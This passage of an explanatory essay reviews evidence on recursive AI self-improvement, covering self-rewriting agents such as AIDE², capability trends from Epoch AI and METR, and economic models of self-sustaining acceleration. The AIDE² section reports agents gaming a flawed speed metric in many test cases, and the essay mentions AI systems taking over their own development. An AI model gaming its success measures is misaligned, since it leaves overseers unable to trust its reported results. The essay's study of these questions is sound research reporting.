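AI systems come closest to meeting all three conditions in software, because programs are easy to test and a computer can save every improvement. AlphaEvolve, which found the faster way to multiply matrices, builds new programs from the best earlier ones, so its search can accumulate discoveries that no person made. However, the search does not change the procedure that proposes the programs.

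The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to the agent itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are usually impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on programming tests instead. Some later systems choose which agents to modify by how well their descendants have done, much as a cattle breeder judges a bull by his calves. Others can also rewrite the routine that proposes the changes.

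Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gave the most detailed test of this kind. They work at Weco AI, the company that makes the system, AIDE². It has an inner agent that does AI research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code:

1. The outer agent reads the code and past scores, and proposes a new version of the inner agent.
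2. The new version attempts a fixed set of tasks, such as training a model or improving a program for a logistics puzzle, on a fixed budget.
3. The software scores its solutions on data that the inner agent could not see.
4. The new version replaces the old one only if its average score is higher.

Because the budget never changes, a higher score has to come from a better method and not from more computation.

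In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites, so the number of improvements depends a lot on chance.

A human engineer might make the same changes. The original agent always worked on its best attempt so far, and nearly all its solutions descended from a single draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made each request between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the later tests. Another new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but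 Srikanth and colleagues found that it never changed a choice. They do not know which parts of the final code matter, a problem that biologists also have with genomes.

The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on four sets of tasks not used to select it. On one set, improving a weather-forecasting program, the final agent and an agent from the middle of the run both found similarly large gains in all three attempts, while the original and production agents each did so at most once. But the mid-run agent did better than the final one on two of the four sets, so later versions were not better at everything.

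Srikanth and colleagues also tested how often agents exploited a flawed measure of success. The agents had to make parts of a neural network run faster, and the researchers then checked whether the gains held up in real training. The final agent failed this check in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the production agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent failed only about three fewer than the production agent. Its improvement over the original agent, about nine cases, is more convincing.

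AIDE² was less recursive in this run than its description suggests. The production agent did all the rewriting, so no improved agent took over that work. The language models also stayed the same. Five of the seven improvements came in the first half of the run, so there was no sign of acceleration.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the production agent in three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to show that this difference was real, and more runs would have cost too much. The experiment shows that an agent can find improvements that carry over to new tasks, but it does not settle whether a better research agent is also better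 at improving research agents.

### Selection by the agents' own judgement

These three systems rely on automatic tests, whereas the agent described in *AREX* (2026) relies more on its own judgement. It researches a question, writes a provisional answer and gives it a confidence score. If the score is high enough, it accepts the answer. Otherwise it keeps its useful findings and investigates further, or starts again if the findings are poor. This loop improves the answer to one question but doesn't improve the agent itself, and the agent will accept any mistake it is confident about.

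The agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem shared their intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. According to OpenAI's account, as Lo and Zhao relate it, the agents reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Since the full check came at the end, the agents apparently had to choose among many unfinished ideas without it. This is some evidence that AI systems can keep picking out promising ideas and building on them for several days, but it comes from mathematics, where a computer could eventually check the result.

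| System | What varies | What later attempts inherit | What selects | Does the language model change during the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The better programs | Automatic tests | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | An archive of earlier agents | Programming tests | No |
| AIDE² | An agent's code | The best version so far | Scores on hidden data | No |
| AREX | Answers to a question | Useful findings on that question | The agent's confidence | No |
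| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Approaches to a proof | Shared findings | The agents' judgement, then a proof checker | OpenAI reported no change |

Some other recent systems adjust both the model's parameters and the surrounding code. But a fixed model does not rule out a jump like the human one, because people became powerful without redesigning their brains. Byrnes therefore treats AI systems that do ordinary AI research as a separate matter.

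By this standard, AIDE² resembles human culture more closely than a laboratory's next model does. But people have kept finding improvements for thousands of generations and have moved into fields their ancestors could not have imagined. AIDE² found seven improvements in eight days, and all of them served goals that people had set.

### How fast the leading models improve

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to measure whether AI research as a whole is speeding up, which experiments on single systems cannot show. Epoch AI combines each model's results on at least four of more than three dozen tests, because any single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. The best models without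 such training improved by 6 points a year.

As with chess ratings, a straight line on this index can represent explosive growth on another scale. Across many models, the index rises by about 15 points when the computation used for training grows tenfold. The leading models have gained 14 points every year, which is equivalent to multiplying training computation by between eight and nine each year. Acceleration on the index would mean that this yearly multiplier was itself growing.

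The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval covers more than five months of progress at the current rate, so a new acceleration would be slow to show up in the index.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, by fitting each to early results and testing how well it predicted later ones. It used four measures: the index, METR's time horizon (described below), a combination of mathematics tests, and a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML.

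The first three measures showed clear acceleration. Overall, a pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted well, so the analysts could not rule out continuing acceleration. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised, or because the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

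The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. This is what one would expect from Pope's requirement, because reinforcement learning works best in such fields. Progress may have sped up less in other fields.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In its January 2026 table, this length, called the horizon, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (a factor of 17 a year), compared with every 196 days since 2019 (a factor of 3.6 a year). These estimates depend heavily on the method used. METR later made a correction that reduced some recent values by up to 20%, and Anthropic has since given a doubling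 time of about four months, a factor of 8 a year.

METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, and it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more. This measure could therefore have missed a further acceleration in 2026. A 16-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do any job for two working days, because METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most work.

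### How much AI contributes to AI research

The best information about AI's part in this progress comes from the AI laboratories, which have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude writes most of the code the company adds to its products and research. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while a headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90%. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

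*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), gives other figures. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

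OpenAI's figure measures its spending on AI help, and lines of code measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results. The bottlenecks Thorstad described also apply. If writing code takes 40% of a research project and AI makes that part eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.5 times faster. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company said it had not found that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

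According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could keep making researchers more efficient while people choose the direction, or AI systems could take over their own development. Anthropic places itself on the second path and considers a stall unlikely because the trends have not flattened. But many trends look like this shortly before they flatten, as Thorstad's population example shows.

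### Whether the improvement could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if this loop returns more than went into it:

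return to research × extra research per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research resources have also tripled. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

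To estimate the actual figure, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

At 9% per point, if a laboratory permanently increased its research effort by 10%, better models would eventually add about another 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on. The loop more than doubles the effect of the original increase, but each gain is only a little over half the size of the previous one, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

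The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table repeats the calculation with four estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and keeps their figure for the growth of research effort.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
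| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, is only 4% per point and falls short in every row. Their calculation is therefore moderate evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it cannot show how far away such acceleration is. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value.

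Even if the loop crossed the threshold, AI systems might become much better at the well-defined tasks that improve algorithms without improving as quickly at running a company or designing a drug. The acceleration might also end quickly if AI can improve only some parts of the training process, because the other parts would soon account for most of the cost. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

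Computing power could be another limit. Some algorithmic improvements bring large benefits only in very large training runs. If most are like this, a laboratory whose AI systems discovered excellent algorithms would still have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way around this limit, in which revenue from more capable models can pay for chips and data. That loop involves factories and power stations, so it would be slower than one that runs entirely in software.

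### Comparing the record with the human jump

The measurements fit a single increase in speed better than a jump like the one humans made. Around the end of 2024, progress on several measures became two to three times as fast, then continued at roughly the new rate. By comparison, Hanson estimates that farming made economic growth about 250 times faster. The recent increase also has an ordinary explanation. Developers found a training method that works well when software can check the answers, and then spent heavily on it.

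This does not refute Soares's prediction or Byrnes's more gradual version of it. Byrnes expects the change to come when AI systems meet his three conditions in any field, and he thinks the transition will probably take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years. Its early stages might not stand out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI progress can pass the point of self-sustaining growth without any visible break, especially when improvements take a long time to feed back into research. In that model, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the threshold has been passed. A laboratory that triples its spending may progress quickly even if its improvements do little to speed up further research, while one with strong feedback may progress slowly at first.

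More direct measurements could separate the possibilities:

| Measurement | A jump like the human one | Steady acceleration from AI research | A single increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work for months with a fixed model and budget | Gains continue and spread to new fields | Gains continue mainly in AI research | Gains level off |
| Each improved agent takes over the job of improving the next | Each takes far less work to find the next gain | Each takes somewhat less work | No lasting difference |
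| Extra research productivity per index point | May stay low, because the gains do not depend on new models | Rises past the threshold | Stays below the threshold |
| Progress where no program can check the answers | Speeds up as well | Speeds up late or only slightly | Stays slow |

The second test would extend Srikanth and colleagues' test, with many more repetitions and several changes of agent instead of one. For the third, a laboratory could give randomly chosen research teams a newer model while others kept the old one, and compare how much useful research each team completed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both. They also want laboratories to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI assistance, and the computation needed for each new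 model. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a faster model came from AI systems that had improved their own research or from a larger budget.
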